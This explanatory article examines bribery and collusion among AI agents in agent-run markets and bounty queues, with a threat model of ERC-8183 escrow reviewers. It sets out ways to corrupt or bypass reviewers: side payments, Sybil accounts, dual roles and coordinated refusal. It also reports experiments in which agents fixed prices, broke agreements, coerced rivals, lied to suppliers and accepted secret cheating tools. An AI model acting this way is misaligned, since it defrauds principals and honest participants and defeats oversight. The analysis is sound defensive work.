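# Collusion and bribery among AI agents in agent-run markets and bounty queues

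## What agent-run markets and bounty queues are, and what counts as a bribe

An agent-run market is a market in which some of the buyers, sellers or judges are AI agents. An AI agent is a language-model program that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. In the markets discussed here, those tools include a wallet. A bounty queue is a simple agent-run market in which tasks are listed with stated rewards. Agents claim tasks, do them, and collect the reward once a reviewer accepts the work. The reviewer may be the party that posted the task, an outsider, or another agent. Because the reward depends on the reviewer's verdict, agents have a financial reason to influence it, and an agent that can buy data with its wallet can also try to pay the reviewer.

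### How an agent gets a wallet and pays

A wallet here is a private cryptographic key plus the software that signs transfers with it. Anyone who can get transfers signed with the key can spend, so an owner can give an agent a command that produces signatures and keep the key somewhere else. Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency company, offers a wallet that works this way. The agent logs in with a one-time code from an email and can hold USDC (a digital token pegged to the US dollar), send it, or buy services with it, while the key stays on Coinbase's systems. According to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, an owner can limit spending per session and the size of each transaction.

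Limits like these cap the size of a bribe but don't restrict what a payment is for. Coinbase also has a stricter set of tools that lets an agent pay only for services that use a protocol called x402. According to Coinbase, such an agent cannot send money to an arbitrary address or change its own limits. With another product, the agent has no separate wallet and makes x402 payments from its owner's existing Coinbase balance.

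The name x402 comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which has been in the web's specifications since the 1990s, though hardly anyone has used it. The protocol adds a price and a payment to an ordinary exchange between a program and a web server. Coinbase's *How x402 works* breaks a purchase into nine steps, which run roughly as follows. The buying agent asks for a resource. The server responds that payment is required and gives the price, the payee and the payment options. The agent repeats its request with a signed payment attached. The server has a third party, the facilitator, verify the payment. The server then does the work, has the facilitator settle the payment, and returns the result.

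Most of the markets below run on the Base blockchain. According to its guide, *x402 payments*, no human needs to approve the purchase once the owner has funded the wallet. An owner can also tell an agent to set up a paid endpoint for market data at $0.01 a request, which other agents will then pay. This weakens the stricter wallet somewhat. If a reviewer's agent can open an endpoint and charge $30 for "market data", a worker's agent can buy that data once, within its limits and without sending money to an arbitrary address. This is an inference from how the protocol works, not a reported case.

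Coinbase has handed the protocol to the x402 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Google, Mastercard, Stripe and Visa. It is less clear how much agents buy from one another. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days to June 2026, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. They classed 21.20% of the payments as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money only circled within a closed group of wallets. Another 63.78% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets, which could be somebody inflating the count or a wallet company's internal bookkeeping. At most $20.3 million of the total was not provably manufactured, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could identify from the public catalogue.

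So the headline number of payments is a very poor measure of the size of the agent economy, because the blockchain leaves out much of the context. It records which wallet signed, which received and the amount, but not who controls either wallet or the web exchange that led to the payment. A bribe sent as an x402 payment therefore leaves the same kind of trace as a purchase of weather data.

### One task, from posting to payment

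Suppose a firm's agent offers $200 to have a software fault fixed. The agent posts the task with its acceptance criteria and moves $200 into escrow, usually a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) that holds the money until a stated condition is met. A worker's agent claims the task, does the job and submits the result. The worker normally keeps the files off the blockchain and records only a hash there, a short fingerprint that anyone can use later to check that the files are the same. A reviewer compares the submission with the criteria and accepts or rejects it. The escrow pays the worker if the submission is accepted and typically returns the money to the poster if it is rejected. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard for this arrangement, calls the poster, worker and reviewer the client, provider and evaluator.

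| Quantity in the example | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bounty | $200 |
| Worker's cost of honest work | $80 |
| Worker's cost of worthless work | $5 |
| Reviewer's fee for a verdict | $10 |
| Reviewer's deposit | $100 |
| Chance that an approval is re-checked | 10% |

The reviewer forfeits the deposit if a re-check (a second, independent examination) finds that it approved work it should have rejected. A worker who does the job honestly and is paid clears $120. A worker who submits junk loses $5 if the reviewer rejects it and clears $195 if the reviewer approves it. Submitting junk therefore loses money when the reviewer is careful, but it earns more than honest work when the reviewer will approve it for a bribe of less than $75.

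### Two queues, as their operators describe them

AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn* is a bounty queue in beta on Base, where both humans and agents can be buyers or workers. A buyer funds a task and either picks a worker or lets the first eligible one start. The worker stakes 30% of the task's value for its first completed task, 20% for the next two and 10% after that. On approval, the worker gets its stake back plus 90% of the bounty, and the platform keeps 10%.

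The buyer decides whether to accept the work, with no separate reviewer, and the contract approves it automatically if the buyer doesn't respond within 48 hours. If the buyer rejects the work, the worker loses stake. The platform still keeps its fee and can temporarily lock part of a low-trust buyer's refund, which the operator says discourages bad-faith rejections. All of this information comes from the operator, including the claim that no administrator can override the contracts.

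Of the twenty finished, expired or cancelled tasks in one September 2026 listing in AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Marketplace*, eleven ask for backlinks, directory listings or promotional posts. Three more ask the worker to recruit new task creators for Claw Earn itself.

AgentBounty is a plan for a queue with reviewers separate from the buyer. A curator admits each reviewer, who stakes a token called BOUNTY against its signed verdicts. Each verdict goes through a challenge window before any payout. If someone contests the verdict, the escrow stops, with the reviewer's stake at risk, until a dispute process either pays the worker or refunds the sponsor. The founder lists reviewer collusion as a risk because a small set of reviewers can coordinate more easily, and the first paid version is planned to start with a small set.

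None of it has been tested with real money. AgentBounty's *Plain-English FAQ* stated in May 2026 that no live escrow product existed. It also isn't settled who the reviewers will be. AgentBounty's page about the mechanism describes the reviewer as an "admitted human", while its roadmap has agents reviewing from version 0.3.

Elsewhere, software already helps judge submissions, at least according to its makers. Tonik's *BountyBook* advertises a task market where a language model checks each submission against the specification, and a pass releases the escrow. A service called task-grader sells scores and pass-or-fail opinions to requesters with many submissions waiting on Taskmarket (2026), another USDC escrow market. It charges $0.10 a call, paid over x402. Requesters on Taskmarket still decide, but busy ones may well follow the service's opinion.

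### What makes a payment a bribe

A bribe is anything of value that one party gives or promises so that another will break a duty owed to a third party. In a bounty queue, this is usually the reviewer's duty to judge work by the stated criteria, which it owes to the poster and to other workers who rely on fair review. A worker who offers $30 for an approval has offered a bribe even if the reviewer turns it down. The thing of value need not be money, since a reviewer who also works in the queue might prefer a favourable verdict on its own next submission.

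Whether a payment is a bribe depends on who pays and what the recipient owes to whom. If nobody claims the $200 task, the poster can raise the bounty to $300 without changing anyone's duties. The poster can also add a $20 tip for delivery before noon, since the worker already owes its work to the poster and the tip only buys more of it. But if the worker sends the reviewer $30 for an approval, that is a bribe, because the reviewer owes the poster an honest verdict. It is still a bribe if the work is good, because the reviewer would have sold the same approval to anyone.

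Paying a reviewer for speed is harder to classify. If the market sells priority review at a posted price, then $20 for a quick verdict is a fee. If the rules require reviewers to take submissions in order, the same $20 paid privately is a bribe, even if the verdict is honest, because it pushes other workers back in the queue. If the rules don't cover review order, there is no clear way to classify the payment. An operator who wants to forbid bribes therefore has to write down first what reviewers owe and to whom.

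A kickback is a bribe paid out of the money that the bribed decision releases. The worker collects the $200 and passes $40 to the reviewer who approved the payment. The worker needs no cash up front, but the reviewer has to trust the worker to pay afterwards.

An open commission can look similar. In *I built a way for AI agents to earn real money*, Reich describes a referral scheme at his own market, TaskBounty. An agent attaches a referral link to its finished work and earns a $20 credit if the client signs up through the link and posts a funded task. The terms are public, and Reich says the rules bar the referrer and client from sharing a wallet address. The credit would become a kickback if a principal asked its agent to find the best market for a job and the agent chose TaskBounty to earn the $20 without telling the principal about it.

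In extortion, the party with power makes the threat. For example, a reviewer tells a worker that it will reject good work unless the worker pays $30. The worker has already spent its $80, so it clears $90 if it pays and loses $80 if it refuses and the reviewer carries out the threat. The worker is the victim, because it is paying for something it was already entitled to. On the blockchain, though, this payment can look exactly like the $30 bribe above, so an operator who sees only the transfer can't tell them apart.

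Collusion is the widest of these terms. It means cooperation between participants that harms others whom the market's rules are meant to protect, and it needs no payment. Two reviewers collude if they approve each other's submissions without properly checking them. Workers who settle into never underbidding one another also collude, even if they never exchange a message about it, which economists call tacit collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as the three ways in which groups of agents fail, and uses "collusion" to mean, roughly, undesirable cooperation. That definition suits a survey of all multi-agent systems, but a market operator needs a narrower one to enforce, so the definition here refers to the market's rules. Most experiments so far have tested price-fixing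 or joint rule-breaking, and an agent's willingness to keep prices up with its rivals doesn't show that it would take $30 for a verdict.

### Why the word can apply to software

The definition of bribery requires a goal that money serves and a rule the agent is supposed to keep. It applies whether or not a program can feel greed or guilt. For example, an agent reviewer might have instructions to grade submissions by the criteria and to cover its running costs from what it earns. A payment helps with the second. If the reviewer accepts junk when offered a payment but would have rejected the same junk without it, the payment bought the verdict.

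*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) draws a similar line for finance in general. It counts software as an agent if the software can start or shape a transaction under delegated authority, so a simple script that controls a wallet may qualify, while a clever chatbot that cannot create obligations does not. Gong builds on principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about people who act for others and may not do what those others want. The question is then whether each economically important step stayed within the mandate the agent's principal gave it.

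In markets like Claw Earn, where the buyer judges the work, whether a payment to the buyer is a bribe therefore depends on whose money the buyer is spending and who keeps the payment. A person who spends her own money and accepts a poor result in return for $50 back has only renegotiated the price. If her agent spends her money, accepts the same result and keeps the $50 in its own wallet, it has taken a bribe at her expense.

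Two related cases fall outside the definition. If a developer writes a reviewing program to approve every submission that comes with a payment, the program is doing what its owner built it to do, and the owner is the one taking bribes. If a submission contains text that gets an agent to approve it without any payment, such as an instruction disguised as part of the grading criteria, that is manipulation. Taskmarket guards against manipulation through text by telling agents to treat task descriptions, messages and submitted files as untrusted data that cannot override their instructions or wallet policy. In practice, bribery and manipulation can be hard to tell apart, because an offer of money also reaches a language model as text, and the model may be responding to the wording rather than the money.

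## Finding the points where a payment can buy a verdict

An operator can look for places where a bribe would work before any agent offers one. For every decision that moves money or changes a participant's record, the operator lists who can make it alone, who gains from each possible outcome, and how whoever gains could pay the decision-maker. If one participant makes a decision alone and the outcome is worth money to someone else, a payment can buy that decision.

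Job titles don't reliably show whose decisions a payment can buy. In the $200 software fix, the reviewer is the obvious entry on the list, but if the reviewer follows the score of an automated grading service, whoever controls that service also controls the verdict. So does anyone who can rewrite the escrow contract. Inaction also belongs on the list if the escrow has a deadline, because the money goes to somebody when the deadline passes.

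### ERC-8183, state by state

The draft standard ERC-8183 is good to practise on because its rules are short and come with working code. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, found that the standard had limited deployment in early 2026, mostly on the platform of Virtuals Protocol, whose experience it builds on.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a job that passes through four states: Open, Funded, Submitted and Terminal. In the Open state, the poster creates the job, names the reviewer and sets a deadline. The poster can choose the worker then or later. No money is in escrow yet, and the poster can still cancel. The standard has no way to change the reviewer after this point.

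The job becomes Funded when the poster moves the $200 into escrow. The poster can't take the money back before the deadline, which protects a worker who has started. But the reviewer can already reject the job without seeing any work, and a rejection returns the $200 to the poster. A poster that regrets the job could therefore pay the reviewer to reject it, perhaps after the worker has spent most of its $80.

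When the worker records a hash of its work, the job becomes Submitted. Only the reviewer can then approve or reject it. If the reviewer does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the poster.

Terminal covers three final outcomes: Completed, Rejected and Expired. The standard provides no appeal. The contract checks that the instruction came from the reviewer's address but never examines the software fix, so a single signature controls the whole $200. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator "can complete or reject arbitrarily", and they suggest reputation or a deposit for high-value jobs.

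Under the refund rule, the poster can pay the reviewer to do nothing until the job expires, which is less noticeable than buying a wrongful rejection. The record then shows an expired job, and the standard's suggested reputation marks for expiry apply to the poster or the worker, never to the reviewer. On Claw Earn, silence counts as approval, so the worker gains instead when nobody reviews the work. The poster also sets the deadline, which in the reference code (the sample implementation that comes with the standard) only has to be more than five minutes away. Before starting, a worker should therefore check that the deadline leaves time for a review.

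The fee in the reference code also gives the reviewer a reason to approve bad work, even without a bribe. The reviewer earns a percentage of the bounty if it approves the work and nothing if it rejects it. At 5%, approving the $200 job pays $10.

That code also lets an administrator set the fees and replace the contract's code. The contract applies whatever fee rate is in force at approval, even to jobs already in escrow. The reference code accepts only hooks that the administrator has allowed. A hook is an optional add-on contract that the poster picks when it creates the job, and it can block an approval until the deadline passes and the poster gets its refund.

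| Role | What it can decide alone | Who might pay it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | Which reviewer, deadline and hook the job has | A reviewer, to get the appointment |
| Worker | Whether to submit anything | A competitor of the poster, to leave the job undone |
| Reviewer | Approval, rejection or silence | The worker, for approval; the poster, for rejection or silence; a rival worker, for rejection |
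| Administrator | Fees, admitted hooks and the contract's code | Anyone who wants a harmful hook admitted or a fee changed |
| Author of the hook | Whether an approval can go through | The poster, to block approval |
| Supplier of scores to the reviewer | What the reviewer believes about the work | The worker, for a high score |

The reviewer may itself be a smart contract. A contract that checks a mathematical proof of the result can't be bribed, but if it only collects opinions from elsewhere, a briber can pay whoever supplies them, and the list needs another row for them.

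### Four attacks on the reviewer

Mao and colleagues describe four ways to corrupt the reviewer in markets like these. The simplest is direct bribery, in which the worker pays the reviewer outside the escrow to approve a fraudulent submission. The contract records a normal approval. The bribe required depends on the reviewer's fee, its deposit and the chance of a re-check.

An attacker can also register many reviewer accounts that look independent, known as Sybil identities, and wait for the market to pick one. If the pool has 20 honest reviewers and the attacker adds 20 accounts, a uniform random draw selects one of the attacker's accounts half the time. With the $100 deposit from the running example, this ties up $2,000, but the attacker gets it all back unless a re-check catches one of the accounts. Random assignment therefore helps only to the extent that the operator can keep fake accounts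 out of the pool.

In the third attack, which the survey calls evaluator-provider collusion, one party controls both the worker and the reviewer. The reviewer receives no offer that it could refuse, and the party need not transfer anything between the two accounts.

The last attack is substitution. The attacker sees a pending transaction that would assign a reviewer and gets its own transaction in first, so its own reviewer takes the job. Plain ERC-8183 leaves little room for this because the poster names the reviewer in the transaction that creates the job, but markets that put a separate assignment step before that transaction are at risk. A similar problem can arise later because the standard fixes only the reviewer's address. If that address is a contract whose owner can rewrite it, the owner can change how the job gets judged.

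These attacks come from threat modelling, and the survey cites no case of anyone carrying one out against a reviewer. Mao and colleagues count escrow theft by colluding reviewers among their more speculative categories. They list two works as direct support for it, the ERC-8183 draft and a Virtuals Protocol source.

Reports of fake accounts are more common, but they come from operators and mostly concern workers. The operator of a market with about 20,000 agents wrote in the *ERC-8183* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a forum for Ethereum developers, that pressure from fake accounts (Sybils) is constant. *Accidentally built ERC-8183*, a post about running a similar market, warns that coordinated fake workers arrive sooner than expected wherever reputation or rewards are at stake, and that adding defences after launch is painful.

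### When one party holds two roles

A contributor to a companion proposal on insuring agents' work raised two such cases in the *ERC-8183* thread. In one, the worker and the reviewer are the same actor using two addresses. That actor spends $5 on junk, approves it and collects the $200. The job is marked Completed, and the blockchain doesn't show that the poster received nothing of value. The fraud can also improve the reputation of both accounts, because the standard recommends recording a completed job in the worker's favour and, optionally, in the reviewer's.

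In the other case, the poster is also the reviewer. The standard allows this for jobs with no outside judge, and it is convenient when everyone is honest because the poster can release the money itself. But the poster can also wait for good work, reject it and take back its $200. The worker then loses $80 and has no recourse. Both addresses appear on the job, so a worker can see this arrangement before starting work, unless the poster has used a second address to hide it.

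A contract can require the poster, worker and reviewer to have different addresses. A developer in the thread on *ERC-8210*, the companion proposal, described an implementation that refuses to fund a job otherwise. This stops one party from using the same address for more than one role, but that party can still use several addresses. A reply in the *ERC-8183* thread explained that the contract can't distinguish two addresses funded by one wallet from two independent parties.

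The *ERC-8183* thread also contains proposals for an arbitrator above the reviewer and for a standard way to ask outside services whether two addresses look independent. Both could help a cheated poster, but each adds another party who could be bribed, so an operator who adopts either one has to add it to the list.

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on posters that judge the work they buy. In its test market, 25 language-model agents hired one another for tasks such as coding, data queries and document work. The poster had to pay the worker at least half of the winning bid and decided on the rest after inspecting the result. It could not see the researchers' objective score for the work. Workers received less than 95% of the agreed price on 14% of the tasks that scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

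Error could explain much of this. For work that scored above zero but below 0.5, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16), and telling the agents to be honest did not reliably reduce the disputes. So an underpaid worker in such a market can't tell whether the poster cheated it or misjudged its work, and neither can an operator who sees only the payment. The stakes are higher in ERC-8183, where a poster acting as reviewer can withhold the whole bounty.

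### Payments inside the bounty

A poster's agent can also build a kickback into the reward. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent posts the $200 task at $240 after agreeing with the worker that the extra $40 will go to the reviewer. The firm then pays for the bribe that gets bad work approved, and the higher reward looks like an ordinary attempt to attract workers. A higher reward deserves a closer look when a worker had already agreed to do the job for less.

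A percentage fee can work as a bribe without any side payment. If the reviewer earns 5% on approval and nothing on rejection, raising the bounty from $200 to $1,000 raises the payoff for approval from $10 to $50. A party that controls both the poster and the worker can set a very high bounty at little cost, because most of the money comes back to it. Apart from any platform fee, it spends $50 and gets a record of a successful $1,000 job to show later customers. The $50 is the reviewer's official fee, so a search for side payments won't find it. An honest poster that raises its bounty also makes approval more attractive to the reviewer, even if it doesn't mean to.

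The task a bounty pays for can also be the misconduct itself. In the crudest case, a bounty could offer $15 to whichever reviewer approves a particular submission. A more careful poster would instead buy the means to rig the review, such as verified accounts to register as reviewers, and these accounts are already for sale.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for agents to hire people. They collected the 303 bounties visible on 20 February, and two coders independently labeled each one. The coders agreed closely on which bounties raised a security concern (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The concerning bounties fell into six classes.

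| Class of abuse | Bounties | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email and phone accounts in bulk |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library and reporting to an automated system |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following a page, with 500 places on offer |
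| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | Getting past an authentication step |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering at a crypto exchange through a referral link |

None of these classes is payment for a verdict, but the account-fraud bounties come closest to the reviewer problem because some offered $12 to $15 per account for up to 100 accounts. If a market required only an email address and a phone number to admit reviewers, 20 fake reviewers would cost $240 to $300 at those prices, plus the reviewers' deposits. This is an inference from the price list, and nobody has reported a case.

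The six classes add up to 35 bounties, but the researchers reported that simple screening rules caught 51 abusive bounties in the same data. The share of abusive bounties could therefore be from about 12% to 17%. The sample is also limited to the site's first two weeks, and more than half the bounties went up in the launch week.

It is also unclear how many of the posters were agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 bounties came through channels meant for software, but people can use those too. The site labeled the poster as human for 300 of the bounties, including all 99. The most active account on the agent channel posted 20 bounties under three names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. This posting looks automated, though a person may still have planned it.

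A larger snapshot from 31 May, examined in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), didn't settle the question. It covered 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Only 72 carried an agent or bot label, and those came from 20 displayed names. The labels are self-reported or assigned by the platform, so they can't show who controlled a task.

In the same study, YeckehZaare also recorded what proof of completion each listing asked for, and found that 102 of the 779 listings specified none or asked only for a minimal written acknowledgement. A verdict on such a task depends almost entirely on the reviewer's word. If someone bought that verdict, a second reviewer would have little to examine, so an operator's list should also note what evidence exists for each verdict.

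One of the researchers on the February study also tried the work. He applied for a bounty, followed an Instagram page and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted his application or paid him. The poster was again the reviewer, and the problem was worse here because it got what it wanted before it owed anything. Mehta and Deshkumar think taking work without paying is widespread, because 35 of the 37 bounties marked as completed showed no worker hired. Posters who closed their listings without getting any work would produce the same figure, and one trial isn't enough to tell which happened.

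### Refusing a task until its reward rises

Workers can also use the bounty against the poster. In the Diagon market, tasks that attract no bids go into what Liu and colleagues call a surge pool, where the reward rises after repeated refusals until somebody accepts. This is a sensible way to price undervalued tasks, but it also gives workers a reason to refuse tasks they would otherwise have accepted.

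Liu's team did not publish the rate of increase and reported no coordinated refusals, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a task starts at $100 and its reward grows by 10% a round. After *t* rounds it is worth $100 × 1.1^*t*, or $161 after five. A worker whose costs are $80 makes $20 by taking the task at once and $81 by waiting five rounds.

Whether workers keep refusing the task depends on how many of them have to refuse. With five workers who each have an equal chance of getting the task in the end, waiting is worth $81 ÷ 5, or about $16 to each, so taking the $20 now is better. With four workers, waiting is worth slightly more than $20 at the start, but by the fourth round the reward has reached $146, and any one of them can take the task for a profit of $66. To hold out to the end, they need to meet often enough to punish a defector, or to share the proceeds. A single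 owner running all the eligible accounts doesn't have to prevent defection or split the proceeds, and keeps the full $81.

The faster a bounty rises, the more tempting it is to hold out. *Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle* describes a service that reports market prices to a blockchain and pays a bounty for the first report. The bounty might grow by half each round, so a $100 reward would reach $225 after two rounds. The final payout is meant to reveal the true cost of reporting, which it does if the reporters compete. If they wait together, the payout depends on how long they can hold out. The poster can limit the loss by capping the reward, but a hard task may then go undone.

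Coordinated refusal belongs on the operator's list even though the eventual verdict on the work may be honest, because the agents who refuse are using one of the market's rules to make the poster pay more.

### Payment without money

Some of the most useful things an agent can offer a reviewer involve no wallet transfer. The most obvious is a favorable verdict in return. Two agents that approve each other's junk submissions each collect $200 for $5 of effort.

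Markets in which everyone plays several roles give agents many chances to swap approvals. In Diagon, where each poster judges the work it buys, Liu and colleagues found that trading links ran in both directions far more often than the roughly 8% expected by chance, so the agents in each such pair judged each other's work. The researchers interpret this as agents seeking out partners they trust, and they report no swapped approvals. Agents with complementary skills would also tend to hire each other. A two-way link is therefore a reason to check the quality of the work both sides approved, but is not enough to prove collusion.

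Computing time is nearly as useful as cash to an agent that has to cover its own running costs. A worker could let the reviewer's agent run jobs on a machine the worker rents, or pay for its calls to a language model. The worker could also offer a login, a private dataset, or early notice of well-paid tasks. None of these bribes has to leave a trace on the blockchain that holds the escrow.

Future appointments are harder to deal with than direct payments because repeat business is normal. Under ERC-8183 the poster names the reviewer, so a reviewer that pleases a busy poster may get 50 more jobs at $10 each. Those jobs are worth $500, far more than the fee for one verdict, and the poster never has to mention them. A rule against payments won't prevent this, but taking the choice of reviewer away from the poster would.

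The table lists the ways to buy a result, including extortion. When one party holds two roles, the bounty itself may be the only payment.

| Who pays | Who receives it | What it buys | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Reviewer | Approval of poor work | Poster and honest workers |
| Poster | Reviewer | Rejection of good work, or silence until a refund | Worker |
| Rival worker | Reviewer | A rejection on a competitor's record | The competitor and the poster |
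| Worker under threat | Reviewer | Approval the work had already earned | Worker |
| Poster, unknowingly | One party acting as worker and reviewer | Nothing of value | Poster |
| Worker, in unpaid effort | One party acting as poster and reviewer | Nothing, since the poster keeps the bounty | Worker |
| One party acting as poster and worker | Reviewer, through a percentage fee | A false record of a completed job | Later posters who trust the record |
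| Poster's agent, with its principal's money | Worker, who passes a share to the reviewer | Approval of poor work | The principal |
| Poster of a misconduct bounty | Any worker who accepts | Fake accounts, borrowed identities or false engagement | People and platforms outside the market |
| Poster, through a rising reward | Workers who refuse together | Work it could have had for less | Poster |
| Reviewer, with an approval | Another reviewer | Approval of its own poor work | The posters of both jobs |
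| Worker, with computing time or access | Reviewer | Approval of poor work | Poster and honest workers |

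## Testing whether agents offer and accept side payments

An operator who knows where a bribe could work still doesn't know whether any agent would offer or accept one. Several experiments from 2026 come close to testing this, though in none of those described here does a worker's agent pay a reviewer's agent for an approval. They cover corruption in simulated governments, price-fixing between rival shops, and secret help between players of a game. They show which conditions change what an agent will agree to, but their rates of misconduct are weak evidence of how common bribery would be in a bounty queue.

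### Bribery in simulated governments

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had language-model agents play government institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament. Each agent had its own goals and powers, and recorded its actions at every step. A separate program, the game master, passed messages between the agents and worked out the results of their actions without introducing corruption. They tested six models under three invented systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and US federal, with 8 to 12 runs per combination and 180 in total.

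Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read the transcripts in segments and looked for abuse of public authority for private benefit. It gave each segment at most one of 14 labels. One label covers bribery and kickbacks, defined as an exchange of value for favourable decisions or rule-breaking. The model also scored the severity of the abuse and its own confidence. A run counted as "core corruption" if at least one segment passed the thresholds under any of eight labels, which include bribery but also embezzlement, falsified records and favouritism.

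| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The researchers don't report the bribery label separately, so these figures aren't bribery rates. Even a count of that label would be hard to interpret, because in one example the study applies it to a passage about fuel syndicates bribing transport officers, which an agent could write without paying or receiving anything itself.

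The way the study counts runs may also inflate the figures. On a sample of 200 segments, people agreed with 82% of the judge's corruption flags, and the judge caught 74% of the segments that people considered corrupt. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that their rates are slightly too low, if anything. That's reasonable for single segments, but the study counts a whole run as corrupt if it contains even one flag, and its 28,112 segments average about 156 per run. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 segment in 100, and its errors were independent, about 79% of clean runs would contain a false flag. The ten clean runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the socialist system suggest that the real error rate is well below that. Still, the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute levels.

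Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 corrupt runs in 10 to 6 in 10 when the institutions around it changed. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in only about one in a hundred comparisons, but this is also the widest gap in the table. The researchers conclude that the structure of the institutions matters more than the model, except for models that fail under every system. But under the socialist system alone, the rate ranges from 0% to 100% across models, so the choice of model matters too. An operator therefore can't rely on a model's clean record in a different market.

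The study provides less evidence on whether a ban works. Its software includes switches that turn off private messages and transfers, and a charter that reads "No bribes. Disclose conflicts. Cite rules. No collusion." S P and Kumaraguru write that light safeguards reduced the risk in some settings, but they publish no rates with and without the safeguards, and every row in their grid for comparing these settings is marked as not run.

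### Price agreements between vending machines

Vending-Bench, a business simulation by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, involves payments. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon to study 20 models in this kind of business, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas, and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. In some experiments an agent worked alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could email one another. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited cutting corners, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*.

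Some agents invented company policies to refuse refunds, and some fixed prices with their rivals. Three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member discovered another undercutting the agreed prices. Based on the agents' written reasoning, Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate. The Harvard Gazette's examples show that such agreements can arise without prompting, but it doesn't report how often they do.

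The agents also paid a fee on the text they processed, so thinking cost them money. According to their logs, they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without looking. A reviewer that pays its own computing costs has a similar reason to skip the check, even if nobody bribes it, so an operator's test should charge the reviewer what it would pay in the real market.

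In July 2026 Andon ran a contest between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with their machines side by side. The agents could email, trade and send each other money, according to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed, so side payments were possible. They knew their rivals were AI agents but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could also complain to a management office, which never acted on complaints.

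Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the agents $1.50 wholesale. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price the next day, Sol reported Opus to management and asked for a fine or disqualification.

Over the six games, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts Opus 5 as proposing or joining a price cartel in all six. These agents' promises to each other were therefore very unreliable once breaking them became more profitable. This is mildly reassuring about kickbacks, which depend on such promises.

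Opus also found a way to pay rivals for continued cooperation. It began to sell goods wholesale and, Inc. Russia reports, offered rivals discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited it, while threatening a price war if they refused. If the discount were 20 cents a bottle, a rival would save 20 cents on each bottle for as long as it complied, so neither side would have to trust the other for long.

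This is a side payment in support of collusion, and the threat makes it partly coercive. It isn't a bribe for a verdict, because the rivals weren't judging anyone's work. But a worker could use the same method on reviewers by selling them something they need, such as computing time, and lowering the price for those who approve its submissions.

Agents' readiness to collude also varies between model versions. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Claude Fable 5 reversed that improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to initiate price collusion when competing against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other, internal simulations. Opus 5 then colluded in every game.

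By September the behaviour had changed again. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times across four arena games and never took part. Its rivals, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, didn't collude either, but all three lied to suppliers. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that those were the distributor's prices. An agent that refuses to fix prices may still cheat in other ways, so operators concerned about bribery need to test for it directly.

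### Secret help in games

The vending-machine agents came up with their own schemes. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) instead tested how agents behave when they are given a way to cheat and told explicitly that it is unfair to the other players.

The researchers offered agents two tools: a private channel to a partner, and secret strategy advice for both partners. An agent that accepted a tool picked a partner, and the tool worked only if that partner also accepted. Refusing carried no stated penalty. The researchers made each offer 500 times to each of four small models and 100 times to each of eight larger ones. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging in their explanations that the tools were unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time.

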